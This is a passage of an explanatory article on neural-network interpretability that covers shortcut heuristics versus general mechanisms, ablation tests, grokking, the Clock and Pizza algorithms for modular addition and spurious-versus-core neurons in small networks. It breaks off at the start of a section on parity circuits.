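# Neural networks that hold both a heuristic and a general mechanism, and how behavioral tests misread them

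## Units, mechanisms and behavioral tests

An artificial neural network is a computer program that uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. A training procedure starts with random weights, runs the network on examples with known answers, and repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from those answers. A person cannot simply read the rule that the network follows from the trained weights.

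A trained network can also hold more than one rule. Many datasets fit both a rough rule that nearly always works and an exact rule that always works, and some parts of a network may follow the first while others follow the second. This condition has no settled name. Terms in the literature include competing subnetworks, mixed phases and semi-grokking, and *partial adoption* is a convenient label, since only part of the network has adopted the exact rule. Such networks are hard to judge by test scores, because a score reflects the combined output of all the parts.

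### A network as a sum of its units

The simplest network in which this can happen has two layers. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, write its output as an average over hidden units. Without the averaging, and without a constant that each unit may add to its input, the formula is

f(x) = a₁φ(w₁·x) + a₂φ(w₂·x) + … + aₙφ(wₙ·x)

Here x is the input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. Each term belongs to one hidden unit, or neuron, which has its own list of input weights, wᵢ. The product wᵢ·x is the sum of the input numbers, each multiplied by its weight, and it is large when the input resembles the pattern in wᵢ. The function φ is the same for all neurons. It is often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a neuron contributes nothing unless its pattern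 is present. The output weight aᵢ sets how strongly the neuron changes the total, and in which direction.

The terms in the formula can have opposite signs. Suppose a network labels an animal a cow if the total is positive and a camel if it is negative. Two of its neurons respond to grass, and each adds 2. A third responds to a hump and subtracts 3. A cow in a meadow gets +4 and a camel in the desert gets −3, so the network labels both correctly. A camel in a meadow gets 2 + 2 − 3 = +1, so the network labels it a cow, even though the hump neuron counted toward "camel".

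When there are more than two possible answers, the network computes a total for each, called a logit. The network gives the answer with the highest logit, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. Each logit in a two-layer network is again a sum over neurons, so a researcher can calculate how much any neuron adds to the right answer's logit and to a wrong answer's.

Language models are far larger and have a different layout, the transformer, but they still work largely by adding up the contributions of their parts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the transformer as keeping a running list of numbers for each position in the text, to which every layer adds something. Attention heads and neurons make these additions. An attention head computes how much weight each position should give to other positions and carries information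 between them accordingly. The neurons are in blocks that process each position separately and have the same form as the two-layer network above. The final list equals the starting one plus everything the heads and neurons added, apart from some rescaling between layers.

The comparison is imperfect because later components in a transformer take the output of earlier ones as input, so their contributions depend on each other, unlike those of hidden neurons in a two-layer network. A single neuron may also respond to several unrelated concepts. "Unit" is therefore best understood loosely as any component that a researcher can examine or remove individually, in practice usually a neuron or an attention head.

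The standard way to find out what a unit does is to ablate it, which means setting its output to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and running the network again. In the example above, ablating one grass neuron brings the camel in the meadow from +1 to −1 and corrects the label. The two versions of ablation can give different results, because fixing a unit at its average keeps the constant part of its contribution and removes only the part that varies between inputs. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, ablated one connection in a small transformer both ways. Accuracy did not change in either case, but the loss rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷ with zero and to 7.25 × 10⁻⁷ with the average. Accuracy depends only on whether the right logit is the highest, so ablating a unit can change the logits without changing accuracy.

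### Heuristics and general mechanisms

A mechanism is the internal computation by which a network gets from input to answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) discusses the standard example of how a mechanism can go wrong: image classifiers that recognize cows well in ordinary photographs but fail when the cow stands on a beach. Most of the cows in the training photographs stood on grass, so detecting grass was a good way to lower the loss. A classifier may also make the opposite error and label a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep.

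Detecting grass to decide whether an image shows a cow is a heuristic, a mechanism that uses a cue that usually goes with the right answer. A general mechanism computes the property that determines the right answer, here the presence of a cow, so it also works where the cue misleads. That property depends on what people want from the network. The training data alone may not settle it, because if every cow in the data stands on grass, the data fit "cow" and "grass" equally well.

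The heuristic and the general mechanism give the same answer on agreement inputs, such as a cow in a meadow, and different answers on conflict inputs, such as a cow on a beach or a meadow without a cow. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) calls these two groups bias-aligned and bias-conflicting, and other papers call them majority and minority groups.

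Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) define the distinction exactly in *Complexity Matters*. Their inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. One function of the string, the core feature, always equals the right answer, while another, which depends on different positions and is easier to compute, serves as the misleading cue. With probability λ, they draw a training example from a distribution over strings on which the two functions agree; otherwise, they draw it from a distribution over strings on which the functions disagree. The cue is no better than chance at λ = 0.5 and is right 90% of the time at λ = 0.9, a value they use often. Natural data also have something like a λ, but nobody sets it, and it is often hard to measure because one must first know what the cue is.

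### Modular addition and grokking

Mechanisms are hard to study closely in networks that classify photographs, because nobody can write down exactly what recognizing a cow consists of. We can do this for arithmetic, and much of the work on small networks uses modular addition, which *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) describes as the most commonly studied function in research of this kind. Modular addition works like a clock, where five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. With a modulus of 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, so 90 + 10 gives 3. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible pairs of numbers to add. The network trains on some of them, with every number presented as an unrelated symbol, and the experimenter keeps the rest for the test.

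A network can get the training sums right by memorizing them, which helps little with other sums, or by computing them. In these experiments, memorization takes the place of the heuristic. Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer computes sums modulo 113. It places the numbers around a circle, so that each becomes an angle, and combines the angles of the two inputs a and b. For each candidate answer c, it then produces a logit made of waves of the form cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which peak where c is the right answer. The network uses five values of k, and the five waves reinforce one another at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. When the team removed the waves with these five frequencies, performance fell to chance, and removing all the other frequencies slightly improved it. This is unusually strong evidence for a claim about a mechanism, and few other tasks allow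 anything like it.

Weight decay partly determines which of the two solutions a network reaches. It is a term in the training procedure that shrinks every weight slightly toward zero at each step, so a weight stays large only if its size continues to lower the loss. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) compared several adjustments to training on a related task and found that weight decay improved performance on unseen examples the most, more than halving the data needed compared with most of the others.

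The same paper named grokking, a pattern that can occur when networks train on such tasks. Accuracy on the training examples comes close to 100% early, but accuracy on the test examples stays low for a long time before rising steeply. In the paper's most dramatic case, division modulo 97, training accuracy was almost perfect within 1,000 steps, while test accuracy took close to a million steps to reach that level and improved very little in the first 100,000.

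The delay varies widely, even between runs that differ only in their random starting values. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained five copies of a small network on a fifth of the sums modulo 97. All five had mastered the training sums by step 2,000. Three reached 99% on the test between steps 22,000 and 34,000, one needed 212,000 steps, and one had still not reached it when the experiment ended at step 400,000. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) shows that grokking also depends on the amount of data, the size of the network and the strength of weight decay. Grokking tends to be milder outside arithmetic, as in *Omnigrok* (2022), which reports it for images and text with a somewhat unusual training set-up.

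Before the steep rise, test accuracy in Manir and Rupa's main run was 19.9%. They describe this as near chance, but guessing among 97 answers would give about 1%. The score is probably higher because their network begins by adding its representations of a and b, and so cannot tell 3 + 8 from 8 + 3. The training set contains a fifth of all sums, so about a fifth of the test sums appear there with the numbers swapped, and a network that had only memorized the training sums would get those right. If so, the network scored about twenty times better than guessing without any general mechanism for addition.

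### What a behavioral test measures

A behavioral test measures only outputs. The tester runs the network on a finite set of inputs and counts the right answers. Barez and colleagues stress that two models can give the same response to every input while using quite different computations.

The result of a behavioral test depends heavily on where the inputs come from. Researchers usually shuffle one collection of examples and hold part of it back for testing. The test data are then *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed) with the training data, so any cue that went with the right answer in training goes with it just as often in the test. If 95 of every 100 examples are agreement inputs, a network that follows only the heuristic scores 95%. The alternative is to test on out-of-distribution (*o.o.d.*) data, which differ systematically from the training data.

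In a small demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these pictures: the shape of the object, its position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing once position no longer predicted the kind of object. To expose a heuristic, the new data have to break the cue it uses. Pictures with stars and moons of random sizes would expose a network that counts white pixels, but a network that goes by position would still pass if the objects stayed in their usual corners. Data can therefore differ from the training data without containing any conflict inputs.

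When testers do find conflict inputs, a model can score far lower on them than on other inputs. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) tested how well BERT, an early transformer language model, judged whether one sentence follows from another. One heuristic for this task is to answer yes whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. It fails on pairs such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists". BERT scored 84% on the ordinary test. It scored between 95% and 99% on sentence pairs where this heuristic or one of two similar ones gives the right answer, and between 4% and 16% on pairs where they give the wrong one.

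Newer and larger models still have this problem. A common test for it is UrbanCars, in which a model must tell city cars from country cars in composite pictures. The background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can both point to the wrong answer. Mertia and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal features of CLIP, a widely used model of images and text. The classifier got 81.18% of the pictures right overall, but only 38.71% in the worst-scoring combination of car, background and object, where chance is 50%. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, made the same kind of comparison for 194 models. Two of them scored nearly the same on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition (83.1% and 83.0%), but 86.4% and 31.2% in their worst groups on UrbanCars. The number of weights in a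 model had almost no correlation with its worst-group score.

Conflict inputs reveal differences that an ordinary test hides, but they still show only the network's answer, which depends on the sum of its neurons' contributions. The network that labeled the camel in the meadow a cow had a neuron for humps, but the grass neurons outweighed it. A network without that neuron would have reached +4 instead of +1 and given the same label. With a stronger hump neuron, the label would have been right, but the grass neurons would still have been there. If a network holds both mechanisms, what can its score tell us about how much of the network follows each one?

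## When a network counts as holding two mechanisms

Before asking how much of a network follows each mechanism, we need a way to check that it holds two. The literature has no agreed definition of partial adoption, but three conditions capture the idea. A researcher who can see and change the inside of the network can check each of them:

1. The network contains two sets of units, and no unit is in both.
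2. Ablating one set leaves a network that gives the general mechanism's answers, and ablating the other leaves one that gives the heuristic's answers.
3. On some inputs, these answers differ.

The network that sorts cows from camels meets all three. Suppose half of its pictures show grass and half show a hump. Each grass neuron then adds 1 on average, and the hump neuron subtracts 1.5. If we fix the two grass neurons at their averages, they add 2 to every picture's score. Pictures with a hump then score −1 and pictures without one score +2, so the labels are right whatever the background. If we instead fix the hump neuron at its average, pictures with grass score +2.5 and pictures without it score −1.5, so the label depends only on the background. The two versions give different labels to camels in meadows and cows in deserts.

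The result depends on the type of ablation. Setting the grass neurons to zero would leave every cow with a total of exactly 0, which corresponds to neither label, so the network would fail the second condition. A researcher who claims partial adoption therefore has to state how they ablated the units. They also have to state how closely the network's answers must match each mechanism's, since the match will rarely be perfect in a real network.

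The conditions apply regardless of how the intact network answers. That network may be right on all, some or none of the conflict inputs, depending on which set of units contributes more.

### Four cases that look similar

Partial adoption is a property of one trained network, and an average over several training runs can suggest a mixture that no single network contains. At step 100,000 of Manir and Rupa's experiment, three of the five copies had mastered the test sums and two had not. Their average accuracy would suggest a network halfway between memorizing and computing, but would describe none of the five.

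Two mechanisms can also share units. If the same neurons serve both, ablating them damages both, so no split into two sets passes the test. In language models, for example, a general mechanism can reuse attention heads that also carry out a heuristic. Such a network holds two mechanisms in some sense, but removing whole units can't separate them.

A single mechanism may occupy only part of a layer while the remaining neurons do little. Training can put the same algorithm into more or fewer neurons, so finding that a third of a layer computes the general rule is no evidence that the other two thirds compute a heuristic. Ablating that third would settle whether they do, because neurons that hold no mechanism will not produce a heuristic's answers on their own.

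A network can represent something without using it. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property such as "has a hump" from a network's internal state. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reviews evidence that probes can detect properties a network encodes but does not use, and that they can score well above chance even on networks with random weights. A probe could read "has a hump" perfectly from a hump neuron with an output weight of zero. That neuron would still fail the second condition, because it could not label anything once the grass neurons were removed.

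This last case is more awkward in transformers, because their later components sometimes compensate when a researcher ablates an earlier one, which interpretability researchers call the hydra effect. An ablation could therefore activate a backup mechanism that plays no part in the network's normal operation. This cannot happen in a two-layer network. In a transformer, it is also worth checking that removing either set from the otherwise intact network changes the logits.

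### The Clock and the Pizza

Modular addition is a useful test of the definition because researchers know in unusual detail how networks compute it. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on sums modulo 59 and described two algorithms: the Clock, which Nanda and colleagues had already found, and the Pizza, which was new.

Both start from the circle of numbers described earlier, on which the number t is the point (cos(wt), sin(wt)). Here w = 2πk/59, and the whole number k determines how far apart neighboring numbers lie. The Clock then has two more steps:

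- It multiplies the coordinates of the two input points to add their angles. For instance, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
- It compares the resulting point with the point of each candidate answer c. The logit is **cos(w(a + b − c))**.

The Pizza never multiplies the inputs:

- It averages the two points. Their midpoint lies inside the circle, at cos(w(a − b)/2) times the point (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)). All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center. On a twelve-hour dial, 1 + 3 and 6 + 10 both make 4. The first midpoint lies toward 2 and the second toward 8, at opposite ends of the same line.
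- It works out which line the midpoint is on. Absolute values make the two ends of a line equivalent, and a pair of ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. Because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, differences between absolute values also double the angle, from w(a + b)/2 to w(a + b).
- It compares the result with each candidate. The logit is **|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))**.

The formulas differ only in the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is 1 when the two inputs are equal and close to 0 when they are nearly opposite on the circle. The Pizza therefore has trouble with nearly opposite inputs. On a twelve-hour dial, for example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10.

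Networks make up for this by running several copies with different values of k, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a Pizza network, it got 32.8% of the sums right, but with its three main circles it got 99.7%. In a second Pizza network, they traced the weights and found that nearly every hidden neuron served just one circle, so the copies ran in mostly separate neurons.

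Those copies come close to meeting the definition, because they occupy separate units and each on its own fails on different sums. But they all carry out the same algorithm, so the network is an ensemble of imperfect copies of one mechanism. Also, a single circle that gets a third of the sums right does not give the general mechanism's answers.

The first Pizza network also had three other circles, suited to the pairs on which the main circles are weak. They were clearly visible in its representation of the numbers, but removing them lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%, and on their own they reached 16.7% accuracy. A researcher who looked only at how the network represents numbers would have greatly overestimated their importance. Zhong and colleagues suspect that these circles were useful early in training and that weight decay later pruned them.

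### Telling the two apart

Every network in the main comparison got all its test sums right, so Zhong and colleagues could not tell from accuracy which algorithm a network used. They defined two measures to identify it.

The first, *gradient symmetricity*, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the representation of a and in that of b. The Pizza adds the two representations first, so the responses are the same. The Clock multiplies them, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. The measure is the average cosine similarity between the two responses, which is 1 if they always point in the same direction. It was 0.99 in a typical Pizza network and 0.33 in a typical Clock network.

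The second, *distance irrelevance*, uses only the logits of correct answers. It is the standard deviation of these logits among pairs with the same difference a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. In a Pizza network, the correct answer's logit depends largely on this difference, so the result is low. Zhong and colleagues treat values up to about 0.4 as typical of the Pizza and higher values as typical of the Clock. Their two example networks scored 0.17 and 0.85.

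Which algorithm a network learned depended partly on its width and its attention rate, which sets how much the network can use attention. Attention can multiply inputs, which the Clock needs. At a rate of 0, every position gives equal weight to all positions, and at 1, attention works normally. Most networks with a low rate learned the Pizza and most with a high rate learned the Clock, though wider networks needed a higher rate to learn the Clock. The algorithm could also change during training. One network with normal attention showed a Pizza-like pattern early on that gradually disappeared.

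Some networks scored between the two types on these measures. Zhong and colleagues call them "possibly hybrid" and suggest that some circles might follow the Clock and others the Pizza. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that the 2023 paper showed both can coexist in one network. An intermediate score doesn't establish this, because a single algorithm with some features of each could also produce it. To establish coexistence, one would have to remove the Clock circles and show that the rest behaves like a Pizza, then do the reverse.

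Even a proven hybrid would probably not be a case of partial adoption. The additional factor in the Pizza formula scales the logits of all candidates on a circle equally, so each circle still favors the right answer. With enough circles, both algorithms are right on every sum, so there are no conflict inputs. The definition is narrower than "two mechanisms in one network" because a behavioral test can mislead only about mechanisms that sometimes give different answers. Memorization and the Clock would qualify, since they give different answers on sums outside the training set.

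### Two algorithms or one

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are not really different algorithms. Their argument starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, a result in number theory for recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose a sum modulo 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits the answer to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on. The answer must be 10, because it is the only number below 91 on both lists.

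A prime modulus such as 59 cannot be split up in this way, but McCracken and colleagues show that neurons do something similar. Each neuron is tuned to one frequency, or value of k. It is active when the answer belongs to a group of numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle, and it raises the logits of that group. Each frequency orders the numbers differently and so produces different groups, and the right answer is the candidate whose logit is raised at every frequency. McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

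The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If it picks m of them at random for a modulus of n, then with a probability of at least ρ the right answer's logit exceeds all others by more than a fraction δ of its own size, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 59, a probability of 90% and a margin of 10%, this gives five frequencies. The number grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues found this logarithmic growth in Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention. In most configurations they tried, replacing the input to each first-layer neuron with an ideal wave also did not lower accuracy.

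They compare the situation to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a network of connected points. One programmer may write it with a linked list and another with a queue, and the compiled programs may look very different, but the algorithm is the same. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, concluding that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, does not arise naturally in practice. They analyzed hundreds of trained networks, as well as a Clock and a Pizza network that Zhong's team had published. In both types, the inputs to the first layer of neurons formed the same disc, the shape that the Pizza's averaging produces.

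The two types of network still differ in some way, or gradient symmetricity would not separate them so clearly. Whether they use two algorithms or two versions of one depends on how much detail the word "algorithm" is meant to cover, and there may be no fact that settles it. The definition of partial adoption does not depend on the answer. Two versions of the same algorithm give the same answers, but addition and memorization give different answers on some inputs, as do a hump detector and a grass detector. Each pair therefore counts as two algorithms, however abstractly they are described.

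*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) reports a result that is more troublesome in practice. A network with constant attention should follow the Pizza algorithm, but in the one they studied, the Clock formula explained 98% of the variation in the logits and the Pizza formula only 86%. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and when they kept only the |x|/2 part, the Pizza formula explained 99% and the Clock formula 85%.

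Most neurons also respond weakly to a second frequency, twice their main one. Yip and colleagues found this second frequency in more than four fifths of the neurons across 151 networks. It adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)) to the logits. The term helps the right answer most when a and b are nearly opposite, which is where the Pizza is weak. The same neurons therefore contain both the Pizza and a correction for it, and the sum resembles a Clock. Ablating whole neurons could not separate the two parts, so separating them required a formula for what each neuron computes.

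### More than one correct description

Two researchers might study the same network and find different pairs of unit sets that meet the conditions. In large models, it is hard to measure how often a network has more than one such description, but in very small ones researchers can try every possible description.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then tested every subnetwork, meaning every selection of neurons and connections with the rest removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they found an average of 536 ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the neurons' activity, or more than 45,000 in total.

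Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They used interchange interventions, which run the network on one input but replace part of its internal state with the value that part has on another input. If that part encodes a step of the algorithm, the output should change just as the algorithm's output would if that step were changed in the same way. They tried two different algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to match an algorithm's steps to parts of the network that passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

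Larger networks could be read as logic gates in more ways. The median number of readings was 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer and 910,000 with five. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of readings, which suggests that there are so many partly because a task like XOR requires so little of a network.

These numbers are only a limited problem for partial adoption. The 85 subnetworks all give the same answers, so no two of them are a heuristic and a general mechanism, and in a network with six hidden neurons they must overlap heavily. But the phrase "the units that follow the general mechanism" wrongly assumes that there is only one such set. If several sets qualify, the share of units depends on which set the researcher happens to find.

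Interchange interventions face another problem when researchers use an alignment map, a trained function that translates the network's internal state into the algorithm's variables. Researchers often use one because a step of an algorithm may be spread over many neurons. The map is usually linear, so it only forms weighted sums of the neurons' values. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without this restriction, one can map any algorithm for a task onto any network that solves it. Their assumptions are fairly mild, mainly that each layer keeps different inputs distinct and can still lead to every possible output. The internal state then contains all the information about the input, so a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's variables itself.

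The experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models on sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right continuation is "Juana". With a non-linear map, interchange interventions on models with random weights matched the proposed algorithm 100% of the time. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues caution that the proof describes an extreme form of overfitting and does not guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. However, their own maps did work on held-out inputs, so the danger exists in practice.

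Ablating whole units avoids this problem because it involves no trained map that could perform the computation in the network's place. However, ablation can miss mechanisms that are spread across shared neurons, as in the network that Yip and colleagues studied.

Several papers from 2026 look for the same ambiguity in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that subnetworks with little overlap can reproduce the same behavior. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports different subnetworks with identical functions in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion weights. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also found several subnetworks for one behavior, but its measurements of what they do showed that they were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons and found that alternatives were common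 when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high, so the ambiguity may also vary from input to input.

Whether a network counts as holding two mechanisms also depends on the size of the units compared. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), subnetworks built from large components, such as whole blocks of neurons, overlap heavily even between unrelated tasks. Those built from single neurons are specific to a task but vary between inputs of that task. Researchers looking for two mechanisms in the same model could therefore find shared units if they compare large components and separate units if they compare single neurons.

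### What an evaluator needs to know

One reply is that this matters little to someone evaluating a network. Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts what the network will do and helps people control it. An evaluator wants to know how the network will answer on conflict inputs and what will change if certain units are removed. Two descriptions that agree on all of that are equally useful to the evaluator, whichever one is true.

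This is largely right, especially for partial adoption. On agreement inputs, removing either mechanism may change nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and recommends more discriminating interventions as the main remedy. Ablating neurons and testing the network on conflict inputs is one such intervention. It can show whether ablating one named set of neurons makes the network follow the background and ablating another makes it follow the hump. The answer doesn't depend on how many other sets would pass the same test.

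The weakness of the reply is that nobody can test every input, and descriptions that agree on all the tested inputs may still disagree on others. If every camel in the test pictures is standing, neurons that detect long legs will do as well as neurons that detect humps, and the difference won't appear until the network is given a picture of a kneeling camel. More varied conflict inputs reduce this risk but do not remove it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends repeating the analysis on a network with random weights. If the method finds two mechanisms there too, its result on the trained network is not evidence that the network holds two mechanisms.

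Ablation can test whether a network contains a general mechanism that works without the heuristic. But a claim about proportion, such as "sixty percent of this network follows the general mechanism", is untestable until someone specifies which units to count and how to choose between several sets of units that qualify.

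## Small networks whose units divide between a shortcut and the true rule

The clearest demonstrations of this division come from two experiments, published in 2023 and 2024, on small networks with one layer of hidden neurons. Both use strings of +1s and −1s as inputs, and the right answer depends on a few known positions in the string. A researcher can therefore see which positions a neuron uses by looking at its weights, which is impossible with most tasks.

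### Core and spurious neurons

The 2024 experiment uses the data described earlier, in which a core feature always gives the right answer and a simpler cue agrees with it in a fraction λ of the training examples. Qiu and colleagues built the core feature and the cue from the same family of functions, so that they could control how much easier the cue was. They used two families:

- A *parity* function multiplies the values at certain positions. The number of positions is its degree. Changing any one value flips the result, so a network that knows all but one of the values still can't do better than guess. The difficulty of learning a parity function grows exponentially with its degree.
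- A *staircase* function adds up x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on, and gives +1 if the total is at least zero and −1 otherwise. Here x₁ alone already predicts the answer better than chance, and each further position helps, so a network can learn the function step by step.

In the main parity runs, the cue had degree 4 and the core feature degree 10. In the main staircase runs, the degrees were 7 and 14. In both sets of runs, the cue was right 90% of the time. The network had 100 hidden neurons and saw new random examples throughout training, so it could not succeed by memorizing.

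Qiu and colleagues tracked training with two measures. *Core correlation* is the fraction of the network's answers that match the core feature minus the fraction that differ, measured on balanced data, where the cue is right only half the time. *Spurious correlation* is the same measure for the cue. A network that follows only the cue has a spurious correlation of 1 and a core correlation of 0, and a network that is always right has the reverse. They considered the core feature learned at a core correlation of 0.95, which means that 97.5% of the answers are right.

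*Decoded correlation* measures how much information about the core feature or the cue is available in the hidden neurons. To calculate it, Qiu and colleagues kept the hidden neurons as they were, replaced the output weights with new ones fitted on balanced data to predict either the core feature or the cue, and measured the correlation as before. Because this probe doesn't show whether the network uses the cue, one also has to look at the original output weights.

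In the parity runs, the network first learned to follow the cue completely, with no sign of the core feature in its answers, and learned the core feature later. In the staircase runs, it learned both at the same time. The cue slowed learning of the core feature only a little up to a λ of about 0.8, but a lot beyond that. Even when the cue was right 99% of the time, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly.

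Late in training, the neurons fell into two groups. *Core neurons* had their larger weights on the positions of the core feature, and *spurious neurons* had theirs on the positions of the cue. Spurious neurons developed large weights on the cue's positions early in training, and almost all of them kept those weights. Core neurons had not taken part in this early growth, and their weights on the core positions grew gradually. The network therefore learned the true rule mostly without converting neurons that followed the cue.

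The result was similar in a deeper, four-layer network trained on staircase functions. Core and spurious neurons each took their input mainly from neurons of the same kind in the layer below.

### Why the spurious neurons remain

Once the core neurons can produce every correct answer, whether the spurious neurons fade depends on λ. When λ was around 0.6, the spurious neurons' total weight and the decoded correlation with the cue both fell as the network learned the core feature. When λ was high, both stayed high even after long training, including when Qiu and colleagues added a penalty on large weights.

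Their explanation starts from a simplified network in which the core neurons together always push the total by an amount r toward the right answer, and the spurious neurons push it by an amount s toward the cue's answer. The pushes add up on agreement inputs and oppose each other on conflict inputs. Up to a constant factor, the average loss is

**−λ log φ(r + s) − (1 − λ) log φ(r − s)**

where φ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the total into the probability that the network gives to the right answer. Every answer is right as soon as r is larger than s. But the loss also depends on how confident the network is, and at λ = 0.9 the spurious neurons make it more confident on nine examples for every one on which they make it less so. Some contribution from the cue therefore still lowers the loss.

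When the core neurons contribute nothing and λ = 0.9, the loss is lowest at s = log 9, or about 2.2. Qiu and colleagues write that this best value of s goes to zero as r goes to infinity, but setting the derivative of their formula to zero gives a limit of log 3, or about 1.1. The best contribution from the cue therefore falls by at most half. At λ = 0.6, it falls from 0.41 to 0.20, so there is much less to preserve. The corrected limit strengthens their case for persistence, though that case still assumes that each group's contribution is the same size on every input.

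This explains why the cue keeps some influence. To explain why the same neurons continue to carry it, Qiu and colleagues prove that a spurious neuron can stop receiving any training signal about the core feature if its weights on the core positions are small enough relative to its weights on the cue's positions. The proof again assumes that the core neurons are equally confident on all inputs. If spurious neurons stop learning the core feature in this way, a small network could run out of free neurons and never learn the true rule.

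### Retraining the output weights

If separate neurons carry the cue and the core feature, it should be possible to reduce the cue's influence by changing only the output weights. Qiu and colleagues tested this by retraining the last layer, once on data with the original λ and once on balanced data. The table gives the average output weights of the two kinds of neuron.

| | Parity, core | Parity, spurious | Staircase, core | Staircase, spurious |
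|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.38 | 0.77 |
| Retrained on the original mix | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Retrained on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

Retraining the last layer on balanced data nearly eliminated the spurious neurons' output weights and consistently raised the core correlation. The gain was largest early in training, when the hidden neurons already encoded more about the core feature than the network's answers showed. Last-layer retraining is also an established remedy for image classifiers that rely on misleading cues.

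The result nearly meets the definition of partial adoption. The two sets of neurons are separate, and the network follows the true rule when the spurious neurons hardly contribute. However, retraining also changes the core neurons' output weights, which ablation would not. A stricter test would keep those weights unchanged, fix the spurious neurons at their average activations and check the answers on conflict inputs, then repeat the test with the core neurons fixed instead.

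The table also doesn't show how many of the 100 neurons were of each kind. Qiu and colleagues give counts only for image networks. They could not sort those networks' neurons by input position, so they retrained the last layer once for each feature and listed the neurons with large weights. In Waterbirds, a dataset where the background usually matches the kind of bird, the layer retrained to recognize the bird relied on 135 neurons and the one retrained to recognize the background relied on 72, with only 6 on both lists. Removing those 6 lowered the score for the bird from 0.834 to 0.779 and the score for the background from 0.826 to 0.816.

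More than 1,600 neurons had been active before retraining, so the great majority were on neither list. It is fair to say that a third of the listed neurons follow the background, but it would be very misleading to say this of the whole layer. The counts also depend on the threshold for calling a weight large.

### A few neurons that compute parity

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on strings of 40 values. The right answer was the parity of three positions, which the networks had to identify from 1,000 training examples. Here the shortcut was memorizing those examples rather than following a misleading cue. The networks showed grokking, meaning that their accuracy on new strings jumped late in training from near chance to 100%.

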